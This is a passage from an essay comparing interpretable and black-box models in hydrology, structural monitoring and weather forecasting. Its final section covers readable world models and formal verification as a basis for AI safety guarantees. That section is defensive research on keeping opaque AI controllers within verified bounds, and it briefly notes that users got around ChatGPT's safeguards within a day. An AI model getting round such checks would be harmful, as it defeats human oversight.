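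Based on these examples, they define a learned model as interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model derived this way. The tank equation qualifies because it follows from the conservation of water, with kV as an empirical formula for the outflow.

The definition seems to let empirical parts qualify too easily. The quadratic formula for the Torricelli tank represents the outflow, so it would count as interpretable even though it predicts that water leaks from an empty tank. Knowing what a whole expression represents gives it scientific content, but doesn't help a reader follow the calculation or find a mistake in it. Sparsity researchers are mostly interested in structural transparency, and much of the disagreement comes from using "interpretability" for both scientific content and structural transparency.

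### Whether a fundamental law can be interpretable

Rowan and Doostan accept that, under their definition, nobody can interpret the basic principles themselves, so a new fundamental law discovered by an algorithm would be uninterpretable. They defend this awkward consequence by comparing such laws to axioms, which nobody expects to derive. In their view, scientists gradually become familiar with ideas such as force, and this familiarity takes the place of interpretation.

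Rowan and Doostan's main historical example is Kepler, whom sparsity researchers often cite as a model. Camps-Valls and colleagues describe how Kepler fitted many ovals to the observations and took four years to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. His search was much like symbolic regression by hand. Kepler's laws were short and accurate, but Rowan and Doostan argue that they became interpretable only when Newton derived them about 70 years later.

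Nobody in 1687 could derive Newton's law of gravity from anything else. If an equation is interpretable only when it can be derived from more basic principles, the law was uninterpretable then and became interpretable after 1915, when physicists could derive it as an approximation to general relativity. Yet its symbols, predictions and uses had not changed. Long before 1915, astronomers could use it to work out what would happen if a planet were twice as far from the sun, and Henry Cavendish had measured the attraction between lead balls in a laboratory.

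So the definition describes whether a deeper theory explains a law, which is worth knowing but separate from whether people can read and use the law. The test proposed at the start was that a model's parts should stand for things someone can check and change separately. It gives a more plausible answer for Newton in 1687, and a less favourable one for the stored-energy formula, since no experiment on the material changes the power 1.314 alone.

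Some programs check formulas against theory. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which generates formulas from data and uses an automated theorem prover to test whether the formulas follow from background principles. AI-Hilbert searches for a formula that both fits the data and follows from the principles, and supplies a proof that a computer can check. Both programs need somebody to provide the principles, so neither can certify a fundamental law.

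### The case for short formulas

Anyone can check a short formula by hand, and often see how it behaves outside the data. The beam equation implies that the displacement starts to fall once F exceeds λ₁/(2λ₂), which an engineer would distrust. Rowan and Doostan acknowledge this advantage but point out that it depends on knowing about beams. A reader who had only the equation for test scores could not tell whether the decline in scores was an error or the effect of exhaustion.

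Short formulas also sometimes extrapolate better. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted 35 minutes of temperature data from a cooling object. The best polynomial's predictions later fell below room temperature, while those of PySR's formula stayed much closer to the true curve. Extrapolating well depends on finding the right form, which a preference for short formulas can prevent. They note that x² and x² + log x are indistinguishable in slightly noisy data at large x, although the logarithm may be scientifically important.

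Rowan and Doostan see a different benefit in short equations, which are more likely than neural networks to be derived later from theory, as Kepler's laws were. They doubt that this helps with empirical formulas such as the one for stored energy, which nobody expects to derive.

A short formula can suggest an experiment before anyone has a theory. In the transport equation, the unfamiliar term disappears where the concentration is uniform. An experimenter could measure how fast the concentration changes in a uniform fluid, and then at a point with the same concentration where it rises or falls in a straight line, so that the spreading term is zero. Reversing the slope reverses the effect of the flow but leaves the unfamiliar term unchanged, so averaging the measurements for the two slopes cancels the flow. Any remaining difference from the uniform case measures the unfamiliar term. A researcher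 could feed the same conditions to a neural network, but would have no formula to suggest the comparison. If the difference is real and grows in proportion to the slope, there is a mechanism to look for. If the coefficient changes from one range of slopes to another, the term is probably compensating for one missing from the list, as V² did for √V.

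## What is traded: accuracy, data, labour and extrapolation

A formula that people can check by hand often predicts less accurately than a model they can't follow. The statistician Leo Breiman thought this was usual, and in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) he graded two methods he had helped develop. A decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which averages many such trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman advised seeking accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

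Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The claim is mainly about tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Once an analyst has prepared such data carefully, simple and complex methods often predict about equally well. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites COMPAS as an avoidable kind of black box, which outsiders cannot follow because a company owns it.

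### The Rashomon effect

The main argument for Rudin's side comes from Breiman's own paper. He imagined an analyst choosing five variables out of 30 for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many will usually fit within 1 per cent of the best one. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" to mean all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

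In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues gave a reason to expect many models to perform nearly as well as the best one when outcomes are noisy. Noise makes complex models fit accidents of the sample, so analysts move to simpler families of models, where a larger share performs nearly as well as the best. This would explain why short rules predict arrests well, since arrests depend on many things the data don't record. There is less reason to expect simple models to do well where the signal is strong and complicated, as in photographs.

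The argument also proves less than a scientist might want, because the set may contain several readable models that contradict each other. Suppose somebody tries the tap at various settings and records the tank's inflow, outflow and volume each time it settles. Two short rules, "volume equals ten times inflow" and "volume equals ten times outflow", both fit perfectly, so the records give no reason to prefer either. Then someone pours 10 litres into a tank that had settled at 20 litres. It now holds 30, the outflow is 3 litres a minute and the inflow is still 2. The outflow rule correctly gives 30 litres, but the inflow rule gives 20.

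This is equifinality again. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which river models with similar predictions implied different underground processes. So the Rashomon effect helps someone, such as a judge, who wants a model that can be audited more than it helps someone who wants to know how the system works.

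Doboszewski and Elder question whether a scientist needs a readable model at all. They study black hole imaging, where both physics simulations and neural networks can be opaque. They consider the simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, opaque because physicists do not fully understand why they succeed in some respects and fail in others. They argue that people can trust an opaque method without inspecting how it works, provided that other methods give an independent check on its results. Such a check is easier to get for a forecast of tomorrow's weather than for a prediction about a policy nobody has tried.

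### River flow, the longest-running contest

Few fields have compared readable and unreadable models as thoroughly as hydrology. A catchment is the land that drains to one point on a river, and the task is to predict each day's flow at that point from the weather. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_t − Q̂_t)² / Σ(Q_t − Q̄)²

Here Q_t is the measured flow on day t, Q̂_t is the predicted flow and Q̄ is the average measured flow. If a river carries 1, 2 and 3 cubic metres a second on three days and a model predicts 1.2, 2 and 2.6, the squared errors add up to 0.2. The squared distances from the average add up to 2, so the NSE is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. Because the formula squares the errors, a few flood days can determine the score.

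From about 2018, LSTM networks beat process-based models on this task by a wide margin, using only daily weather and a list of fixed catchment properties. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) reviews attempts to explain why. Forcing an LSTM to conserve water lowered its median NSE by less than 0.02, so freedom to break the water balance was not the LSTM's main advantage. A hybrid of a network and the standard model HBV also came within 0.02 of the LSTM, but it averaged sixteen copies of HBV. In a later test, sixteen copies with fixed parameters scored 0.71, compared with 0.63 for one copy. Such hybrids also could not show which processes the old models lacked, because networks do almost as well with deliberately damaged equations.

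Xia asked whether one fixed set of equations, with parameters that stay constant over time, could match the networks. Xia started from a model called CaRT, which has 11 parameters per catchment. Any change to the model had to respect three principles: water is conserved, water flows from higher to lower potential, and the equations for a whole catchment follow from averaging over its varied parts.

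The last principle does much of the work, and rain soaking into soil shows how. Each patch of ground can absorb only so much rain in a day, and the limit varies from patch to patch. If the limits follow an exponential distribution with an average of F millimetres, then P millimetres of rain leave

runoff = P − F(1 − e^(−P/F))

With F = 20, 10 millimetres of rain gives about 2.1 millimetres of runoff, and 40 millimetres gives about 22.7. A model with the same 20-millimetre limit everywhere would give 0 and 20, missing the runoff from light rain. Xia uses the same formula for the water a stream loses through its bed.

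Xia improved the model in rounds with AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In each round they looked for a systematic error, traced it to a store or a flow, and derived a change from a hypothesis in the hydrological literature. They kept the change if it improved predictions in a set of development years. In flat prairie basins, for example, the model predicted too much flow, so Xia added hollows to the model that fill before any water runs off. Some spring-fed English streams carry more water than falls on their catchments, so Xia added an inflow from outside the catchment.

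The result, CaRT+, has 35 parameters per catchment. Xia fitted it and the comparison models to data from 1989 to 2008 and tested them on data from 2011 to 2019. One LSTM was a standard one, run continuously through the record. The other, an entity-aware LSTM, uses a catchment's fixed properties to control how the weather enters the network's memory. The table gives the median NSE, first for a single trained model and then for the average of three.

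| Model | 602 British catchments | 593 US catchments | 505 Australian catchments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBV, one copy | 0.825 / 0.827 | 0.690 / 0.694 | 0.707 / 0.708 |
| CaRT, 11 parameters | 0.845 / 0.846 | 0.723 / 0.725 | 0.750 / 0.756 |
| CaRT+, 35 parameters | 0.863 / 0.866 | 0.765 / 0.774 | 0.778 / 0.784 |
| LSTM | 0.869 / 0.879 | 0.751 / 0.781 | 0.762 / 0.788 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.862 / 0.871 | 0.754 / 0.773 | 0.753 / 0.771 |

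As a single model, CaRT+ roughly equals the networks in Britain and slightly beats them elsewhere. The Australian result is the most persuasive because Xia fixed the equations before looking at any Australian data. However, Xia refitted the parameters to Australian rivers, so the test shows only that the form of the equations carries over to a drier continent.

The ordinary LSTM is still more accurate than CaRT+ when three copies are averaged, by about 0.01 in each region. Averaging helps when forecasts disagree. Suppose the true flow is 21 and two models predict 18 and 22. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, while the average forecast of 20 has a squared error of 1. The gain of 4 equals the average squared distance of the two forecasts from their mean. Three copies of CaRT+ differ much less than three LSTMs do, so averaging them gains little. Someone who cares only about accuracy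 would therefore average LSTMs, though the readable model sacrifices far less accuracy than HBV did.

The loss of accuracy is larger where there is no gauge. Xia held back about a tenth of the catchments on each continent and predicted them from their fixed properties alone. CaRT+ had a higher median than the LSTM in Britain (0.755 against 0.723), but a lower one in the United States (0.674 against 0.719) and Australia (0.614 against 0.692). Compared catchment by catchment, the two models differed clearly only in Australia.

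One of the failures shows how building a true law into a model can make its predictions worse. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, much of the water drains into limestone and never reaches the gauge, but nothing in the catchment's listed properties indicated this. CaRT+ has to conserve water, so it routed the surplus down the river and predicted 2.7 times the real volume. The LSTM, which does not have to account for all the water, predicted 1.5 times the real volume.

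### What 35 parameters do to readability

CaRT+ is far easier to inspect than an LSTM. It tracks fourteen quantities. Eleven are stores of water, five of them for snow at different heights, and the other three describe the wetness of the hillslopes, the wetness near the surface and the activity of the vegetation. Every flow has a source and a destination. Xia also labels each added formula by its origin, for example as an exact average of a local law, a postulate or a rule of thumb, so a critic can go straight to the rules of thumb.

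Researchers can also experiment on a model that has separate parts. Xia removed one group of additions at a time and refitted the rest. At Costa Beck, one of the spring-fed streams, removing the group that lets water cross the catchment's boundary lowered the NSE from 0.33 to −4.2. The additions that control fast runoff mattered most in Britain, and those for evaporation in the United States.

The same experiment shows why readers should not take the labels literally. In Britain, removing the five groups one at a time reduced performance by a total of 0.011, but CaRT+ outperforms CaRT by 0.015. In the United States the figures were 0.021 and 0.031. Xia's explanation is that when one group is removed, the others partly compensate for it. A parameter fitted for one process may therefore include some of the effect of another. All 35 parameters are fitted to a single flow record per catchment,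 and Xia says that the physical reality of the individual processes needs further evidence, such as measurements of soil moisture and groundwater.

The system also contains a neural network, which takes 21 or 27 properties of the catchment, such as soil depth and climate, and returns the 35 parameters, but does not simulate the river. A hydrologist can see that a catchment received a certain soil capacity but cannot easily see why. For catchments without a gauge, Xia improved the predictions by altering the properties at random 32 times and averaging the resulting flows. In Australia this raised the score from 0.614 to 0.708 with the larger alterations. The averaged prediction then depends on 32 soil capacities, so a reader can no longer inspect a single value that the model used.

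A reader who finds 35 parameters too many can go back to the model with 11, which lowers NSE by 0.015 in Britain, 0.031 in the United States and 0.020 in Australia, measured catchment by catchment. The smaller model may well be the better choice for explaining a British river to a planning inquiry.

Wang and colleagues took a different route to a readable model. They built theirs from units that each hold one store of water X:

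X_{t+1} = X_t − O_t − L_t + U_t

U is the water coming in, O is the measured outflow and L is the unmeasured loss, such as evaporation. This is the leaking tank in daily steps, with the rates of O and L learned from data. Each of 513 US catchments had its own trained model, and the reported performance is comparable to that of LSTMs. Varying the number of units showed that the appropriate complexity differs between regions. A snowy mountain basin and a dry plain may therefore end up with different diagrams, which suits someone studying one river but makes rivers harder to compare.

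Together, the river studies support Rudin more than Breiman for this task, at least in 2026. But the LSTMs held their lead for years, even though hydrologists already had most of what they needed to build a model like CaRT+. All of its assumptions come from earlier work, some of it from the 1930s. A readable and accurate model may have been possible all along, but finding it took a lot of work.

### Data and computing

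Building known physics into a model should reduce the data it needs, since the model doesn't have to learn that physics from the data. Engineers who monitor bridges and aircraft have tested this, because they rarely have measurements from every kind of weather or load.

Bradley and Cross (2026), in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, compared three Gaussian processes on surfaces that rise and fall in regular waves. The first had no physics. The second assumed a repeating surface and was given its period to within 10 per cent, and the third was given the exact period. They tested all three on an artificial surface and on a metal model aircraft whose wing they shook in a laboratory. They measured how much of the surface each Gaussian process had to be trained on before its error fell below 10 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to an NSE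 of 0.9. They also estimated how many grams of carbon dioxide the training emitted.

| Test | No physics | Period known within 10% | Period known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial surface | 80%, 0.445 g | 60%, 0.420 g | 20%, 0.123 g |
| Aircraft, sparse data | 70%, 0.075 g | 60%, 0.121 g | 30%, 0.098 g |
| Aircraft, dense data | 80%, 2.04 g | 60%, 3.38 g | 20%, 0.209 g |

Physics reduced the data needed every time, by between 14 and 75 per cent. But it raised the emissions in three of the six comparisons. Since the estimate assumes constant power, this means that training took longer. Bradley and Cross point to the extra settings that the physics-based models have to learn. The time for a Gaussian process should grow roughly as

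N³ + HN²

where N is the number of data points and H is the number of settings. This cannot be the whole explanation. In the sparse aircraft test, the exact period cut N from 63 to 27 and raised H from four to five, so both terms should have shrunk by more than three quarters. Fixed costs at each training step probably matter more with so few points. The amounts are tiny in any case, and the saving in data would matter much more for an aircraft that has to fly to collect them.

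Physics can also hinder a model once data are plentiful. In *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (2026), Bradley, Jones and colleagues predicted how far the deck of the Tamar suspension bridge in south-west England moves. Their records ran from September to January, so a model trained on the first part had to predict movement in colder weather than it had seen. The deck's supporting cables expand in proportion to temperature, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the first 500 readings and trained a Gaussian process on the residuals. They compared this with a Gaussian process alone.

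| Error to reach, as a share of the variance | Data needed with the straight line | Data needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 10% of the period | 30% of the period |
| Below 10% | 70% of the period | 30% of the period |

The linear model helped at first because it extrapolates sensibly to cold temperatures. It later became a hindrance, partly because the bridge's response to temperature is not exactly linear. Bradley and colleagues suggest that removing the easy part of the pattern may also have left a harder one to learn. When neural networks replaced Gaussian processes, the linear model helped at every level of accuracy.

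In another of their tests, the physics made almost no difference. They predicted the strain in an aircraft's wing from either seven raw sensor readings or five physical quantities calculated from them, such as forces and air pressure. The neural network did slightly better with the raw readings, some of which were already almost proportional to the strain. The Gaussian process was more reliable with the physical quantities, because its error then stayed steady as the data grew instead of rising as it did with the raw readings.

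These tests cannot show how often physics helps, because Bradley and colleagues chose problems where it had already improved predictions. Teofilovic, Hernandez Fernandez and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for optical amplifiers, lasers and meshes of interferometers (devices that combine light beams) in *Beyond white- and black-box modeling tools in optical communications and optical computing*. They write that the purely data-driven models run fast but typically need a lot of data and generalise poorly, and they favour hybrids for that reason.

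### Labour

These comparisons all leave out the hours people spent. Someone had to know that the wing vibrates at a regular period, or that the cables expand linearly. Rudin concedes that a readable model can take more computing and expert knowledge to build than a black box. In return, the experts can find mistakes in the readable model.

AI agents have begun to change how much labour this takes. Xia's loop went from an observed error to a trained and tested candidate within hours, so Xia could try many more hypotheses. Xia guided the search throughout and often used knowledge of how catchments work to redirect the agents. The agents could also draw on a century of published hypotheses. In a field without such a literature, they would have had to invent the processes as well as test them.

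The more formulas someone tries against the same records, the more likely it is that one fits by luck. Xia chose nearly all the changes using the development years, which came before the years used for the final scores. The one exception was a snow store for Britain, which Xia adopted after seeing test results and then confirmed on the development years. The Australian rivers provide a further check against lucky fits, since no change to the model depended on them.

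### Why equations should hold outside the data, and which parts may not

Modellers can trust an equation beyond its data when the evidence for its form comes from elsewhere. They don't need records of a tank at 80 litres to know that its volume changes by inflow minus outflow, because water is conserved at every volume. But they fit the formula for the outflow to data from a certain range, and the actual relationship may have a different shape outside that range.

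Xia describes a less obvious way for a fitted part to fail. An equation for a whole catchment averages over many small places, and the average depends on how the water is spread among them, which depends on the climate. The two tanks that a modeller recorded only as a total are an example. Their leak rates are 0.1 and 0.2 per minute. With 2 litres a minute flowing into each, they settled at 20 and 10 litres, and their combined leak rate was 0.133 per minute. If the rain shifts so that the first tank receives 3 litres a minute and the second receives 1, they settle at 30 and 5 litres. The total inflow and the holes are unchanged, but the combined rate falls to 0.114 because the tanks now hold 35 litres in total instead of 30.

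Xia suggests that something like this may be one reason some catchments respond differently to rain after a long drought. A parameter can therefore be correct for its period, have a clear physical label and still go out of date.

In the unusually dry Australian years of 2018 and 2019, CaRT+ predicted 17 per cent too much water in the median catchment. The original CaRT predicted 59 per cent too much, and HBV predicted about two and a half times the true amount. Better equations therefore helped a great deal, but the ordinary LSTM predicted only 7 per cent too much and also had a better NSE than CaRT+. Equations were neither necessary nor sufficient for extrapolating well to these dry years.

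### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Physical weather models solve the equations of air motion, which do not change when the temperature passes the highest yet recorded. AI weather models learn from about forty years of past weather. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that this difference affects how well the models forecast such extremes. They compared AI models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

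They counted weather as a record if it was more extreme than anything in the same place and month between 1979 and 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020 alone, according to Physics World. The AI models underestimated both the number of records and how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that it was as if the models had "an implicit ceiling".

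Another explanation does not require a ceiling. The AI models in that study give a single forecast, and their training minimises the average error, usually squared. The forecast that minimises squared error is the average of everything that might happen. Suppose the weather today is equally compatible with highs of 36, 38, 40 and 42 degrees tomorrow. The best forecast in this sense is 39. Now look only at the days that turned out hot:

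| Days kept | Average of the actual highs | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Above 37 | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| Above 39 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Above 41 | 42 | 39 | −3 |

The forecast is perfect of its kind, yet it falls further short as the threshold rises. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general version. If μ is the average of the possible outcomes Z and we keep only the cases where Z exceeds u, then

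μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

as long as Z sometimes exceeds u and sometimes does not. Raising u discards the mildest of the remaining cases, so the gap can only grow or stay the same. A growing shortfall is therefore no evidence of a ceiling.

Counting predicted records has the same flaw. If the old record is 41 degrees, a forecast of the average, 39, never predicts a new record, although one occurs on a quarter of such days. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome. If it picked one of the four highs at random, it would predict a record on the right share of days, a quarter, but usually on the wrong days.

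Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing the two is not like for like. That is right about the counts, but it does not explain why HRES also had smaller errors on record days. A run that picked at random would also average 39 and fall just as far short on the hottest days. To do better, HRES must have had information about which days would be hot, a general tendency towards extremes, or a more favourable comparison dataset. Wessel and colleagues report that on record days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own physical ensemble more than 80 per cent of the time, which any of the three could produce.

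Which model does best also depends on the score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose second author led the original study, applied several scores to single forecasts from three AI models and HRES. If the record is 40 degrees, predicting 39 on a day that reaches 41 is a miss, and predicting 41 on a day that reaches 39 is a false alarm. Squared error restricted to record days gives the miss a penalty of 4 and ignores the false alarm. A weighted score that covers all days gives the miss a penalty of 1 and the false alarm a penalty of 3. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms. HRES tended to do better when only record days were scored, and the AI models generally did better on weighted scores.

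### Forecasts that give probabilities

Both problems shrink if every system gives probabilities. An ensemble produces many possible forecasts, and if 15 of 50 exceed the record, it gives a 30 per cent chance of a new record. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not. Adding up the scores for exceeding each temperature above the record measures how well the ensemble predicts the size of records as well as their occurrence. This total includes every day, so it penalises both misses and false alarms.

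In an October 2026 paper, Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles and ECMWF's physical ensemble. For records forecast three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 21 and 24 per cent better than the physical ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records that occurred were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI ensembles. Weather station measurements confirmed the overall result.

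They also applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to past errors, to the physical ensemble. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent and it predicted records too often. Much of the physical model's difficulty with record heat was therefore a bias that a simple fitted formula could correct.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and added cold and wind. On the score for the size and occurrence of records, the AI ensembles were 18 to 34 per cent better than the physical one for heat two days ahead and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage narrowed to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. They then moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps scaled to the usual year-to-year variation in each place's extremes. At two standard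 deviations beyond the record, the AI advantage for heat two days ahead grew to 55 to 62 per cent, whereas it should have shrunk if the AI forecasts were capped at the old record.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 of the 5,129 cases of record heat exceeded the record by that much, and several of them may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often. Most of the AI ensembles' gain came from avoiding false alarms, and three of the four did worse than the physical ensemble in the 28 cases. For cold, the gain came largely from the record-cold cases themselves.

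Wind was harder to forecast. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physical one at the old record, but the fourth, a small version of a larger model, was 29 per cent worse. For the most extreme winds ten days ahead, two of those three were about 5 per cent worse than the physical ensemble. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models*, a study of the storms that hit Britain in February 2020, found that both kinds of model underestimated storm winds, particularly more than five to seven days ahead. It compared single AI forecasts with the average of the physical ensemble, which is a fairer match than HRES, and the AI forecasts of surface wind were as good or better.

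### The data that count as the truth

Thermometers don't cover the whole globe, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. ERA5 combines past observations with one fixed version of a physical model, and most AI weather models are trained on it. The alternative is the starting conditions that ECMWF used for its HRES forecasts at the time, which come from a newer version of that model. In the 2020 sample that Van Velthoven and colleagues used, ERA5 had 7,754 cases of record heat and the HRES starting conditions had 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both.

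They went back to single forecasts for that year and measured the two-day-ahead errors against each reference, using the same record days throughout.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES start | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
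| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES goes from last to first when the same forecasts for the same days are scored against a different reference. Over tropical land, the monthly maxima in the HRES starting conditions are noticeably cooler than in ERA5, so each model has an advantage on the data closest to its own. The same could happen with two gauges on one tank. If gauge A always reads half a litre higher than gauge B, a model fitted to A will look wrong on B however well it has captured the leak.

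For wind, HRES outperforms the AI models against both references. This is the best remaining evidence for the original finding, although the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 on days when both they and HRES predicted a record. Independent measurements are the obvious way to settle such disputes, so the station results of Wessel and colleagues are stronger evidence on heat than another comparison of reconstructions would be. Both ensemble studies cover only 2022.

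### Unseen values and changed mechanisms

Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local weather record may resemble conditions found elsewhere in a global model's training data. London first reached 40 degrees in July 2022, for example, but such a model has been trained on many 40-degree days from other places. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this possibility for the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024. A "gray swan" is an extreme that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the available record, and translocation would mean that a model applies what it learned from similar storms in other regions to Dubai.

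Record-breaking weather obeys the same physical laws as ordinary weather, so these studies test whether a model can handle new values of familiar quantities, but not how it performs when the relation between those quantities changes.

Raising the tank's tap to 3.2 litres a minute, just beyond the old records, gives a new value of 32 litres, which nearly any sensible model will predict closely. But drilling the hole wider made the outflow rule fail, even though the inflow and the new volume were both within the old range. A check that the inputs resemble the training data would not have detected the change.

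For a river, the equivalent of the drill might be paving a hillside or felling a forest. With CaRT+, a hydrologist can say which parameters ought to change, such as the amount of rain that the ground can absorb. With an LSTM, the hydrologist can adjust only the list of catchment properties, and in the training data those mostly vary between places, where climate and soil differ too. Xia's tests do not show whether the right change to a fitted parameter gives the right change in flow. Flow records from before and after a forest was felled could be used to test this.

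## Readable world models as a basis for AI safety guarantees

An AI system that controls equipment, writes software or advises people intervenes in the world, often in ways that past records don't cover. Some safety researchers therefore want to check its actions against a separate model of their consequences, called a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the world model with a safety specification, which defines mathematically which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

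Suppose a neural network that nobody can read controls the tap of our tank. The tank overflows at 60 litres, and the specification is that it must never hold more than 40. Grit may clog the hole, but the engineers believe that the leak rate k never falls below 0.05 per minute. Their world model is dV/dt = p − kV, with k free to take any value from 0.05 upwards. If a limiter keeps the inflow p at or below 2 litres a minute, then at 40 litres

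dV/dt ≤ 2 − 0.05 × 40 = 0

so a tank that starts below 40 litres can never rise above it. This holds whatever the network does, so nobody needs to read the network. But somebody does need to read the world model, because the proof depends on its assumptions. If the hole clogs completely, a tap running at 2 litres a minute takes the tank from 20 litres to 40 in ten minutes, and the level keeps rising. A plumber who knows this can happen can find the figure of 0.05 in the model and object to it.

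The usual alternative to a readable world model is to test the AI, but tests can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. Another alternative is to make the AI itself readable. They expect this to be harder in many cases than making the world model readable, though they call it an empirical question for each domain. Their example is chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Chess is a favourable example, since people invented its rules and can list them all.

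### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design | The AI's behaviour in tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator's predictions against real outcomes |
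| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, fully audited by human experts | Each variable, causal link and probability |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws, the starting conditions and the proof |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | The specification and the proof |

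At level 1, a simulator can look convincing and still be wrong about causes. In their survey of learned world models, *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) warn that models which generate realistic video often break physical laws and fail under intervention. Their examples include a glass that shatters before anything hits it and a tumour that shrinks without treatment. They favour building physical constraints into the simulator, as in the physically structured models of the cavity and the shallow water.

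At level 2, an auditor of the tank could check that the system gives reasonable weight to both the linear leak and Torricelli's law. Even if it does, the auditor would not know what other models the system generates or how much weight it gives them. At level 3, the auditor can check each term of the chosen model and measure the leak with a bucket.

Level 4 requires a "sound abstraction", a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed laws could produce. An abstract model of the tank might record only whether the volume is between 10 and 20 litres, between 20 and 30, and so on. If the laws of fluid flow allow the volume to go from 19 litres to 21 in one step, the abstract model must list the 20–30 range as a possible next state. It may also list ranges the water could never reach, which makes the model less precise but not unsafe. Even perfect physics would not be enough for many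 questions. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

Level 5, the highest level, has no world model, like the lowest, but it requires a proof that holds in every possible world. "The controller's output never exceeds 2 litres a minute" can be proved this way because it involves no assumptions about water. "The tank never holds more than 40 litres" cannot, because in some possible worlds the hole is blocked. Level 5 therefore gives the strongest assurance, but only about a narrow range of claims. One system can mix levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for a machine's sensors and weaker levels for its dealings with people.

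### Writing the model by hand or with a language model

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, where they know or can control the surroundings. A model's assumptions are easiest to see when people write it by hand, but that may not be feasible for a model of an economy or an ecosystem.

Language models could do much of the writing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having them write probabilistic programs, which make some of their choices at random. A program for the tank might draw a leak rate between 0.05 and 0.2, calculate the volume minute by minute, and record whether it passed 40 litres. Running the program thousands of times would give an estimate of the probability of the volume passing 40 litres. Someone who disagreed with the range of leak rates could change the line that sets it. Such programs should be fairly readable because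 language models learn to program from code that people wrote. The result could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it.

The proposal does not measure how accurate such programs are, and it lists accuracy as one of the main challenges. In Huang and colleagues' tests of equation discovery, even the best language model usually failed to recover the complete law. Chen and Zhu describe PoE-World, a system of this general kind that combines many small programs into a single simulator. Each program expresses a readable causal rule, but a large collection of these rules may be as hard to follow as a large Bayesian network.

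### Bengio's Scientist AI

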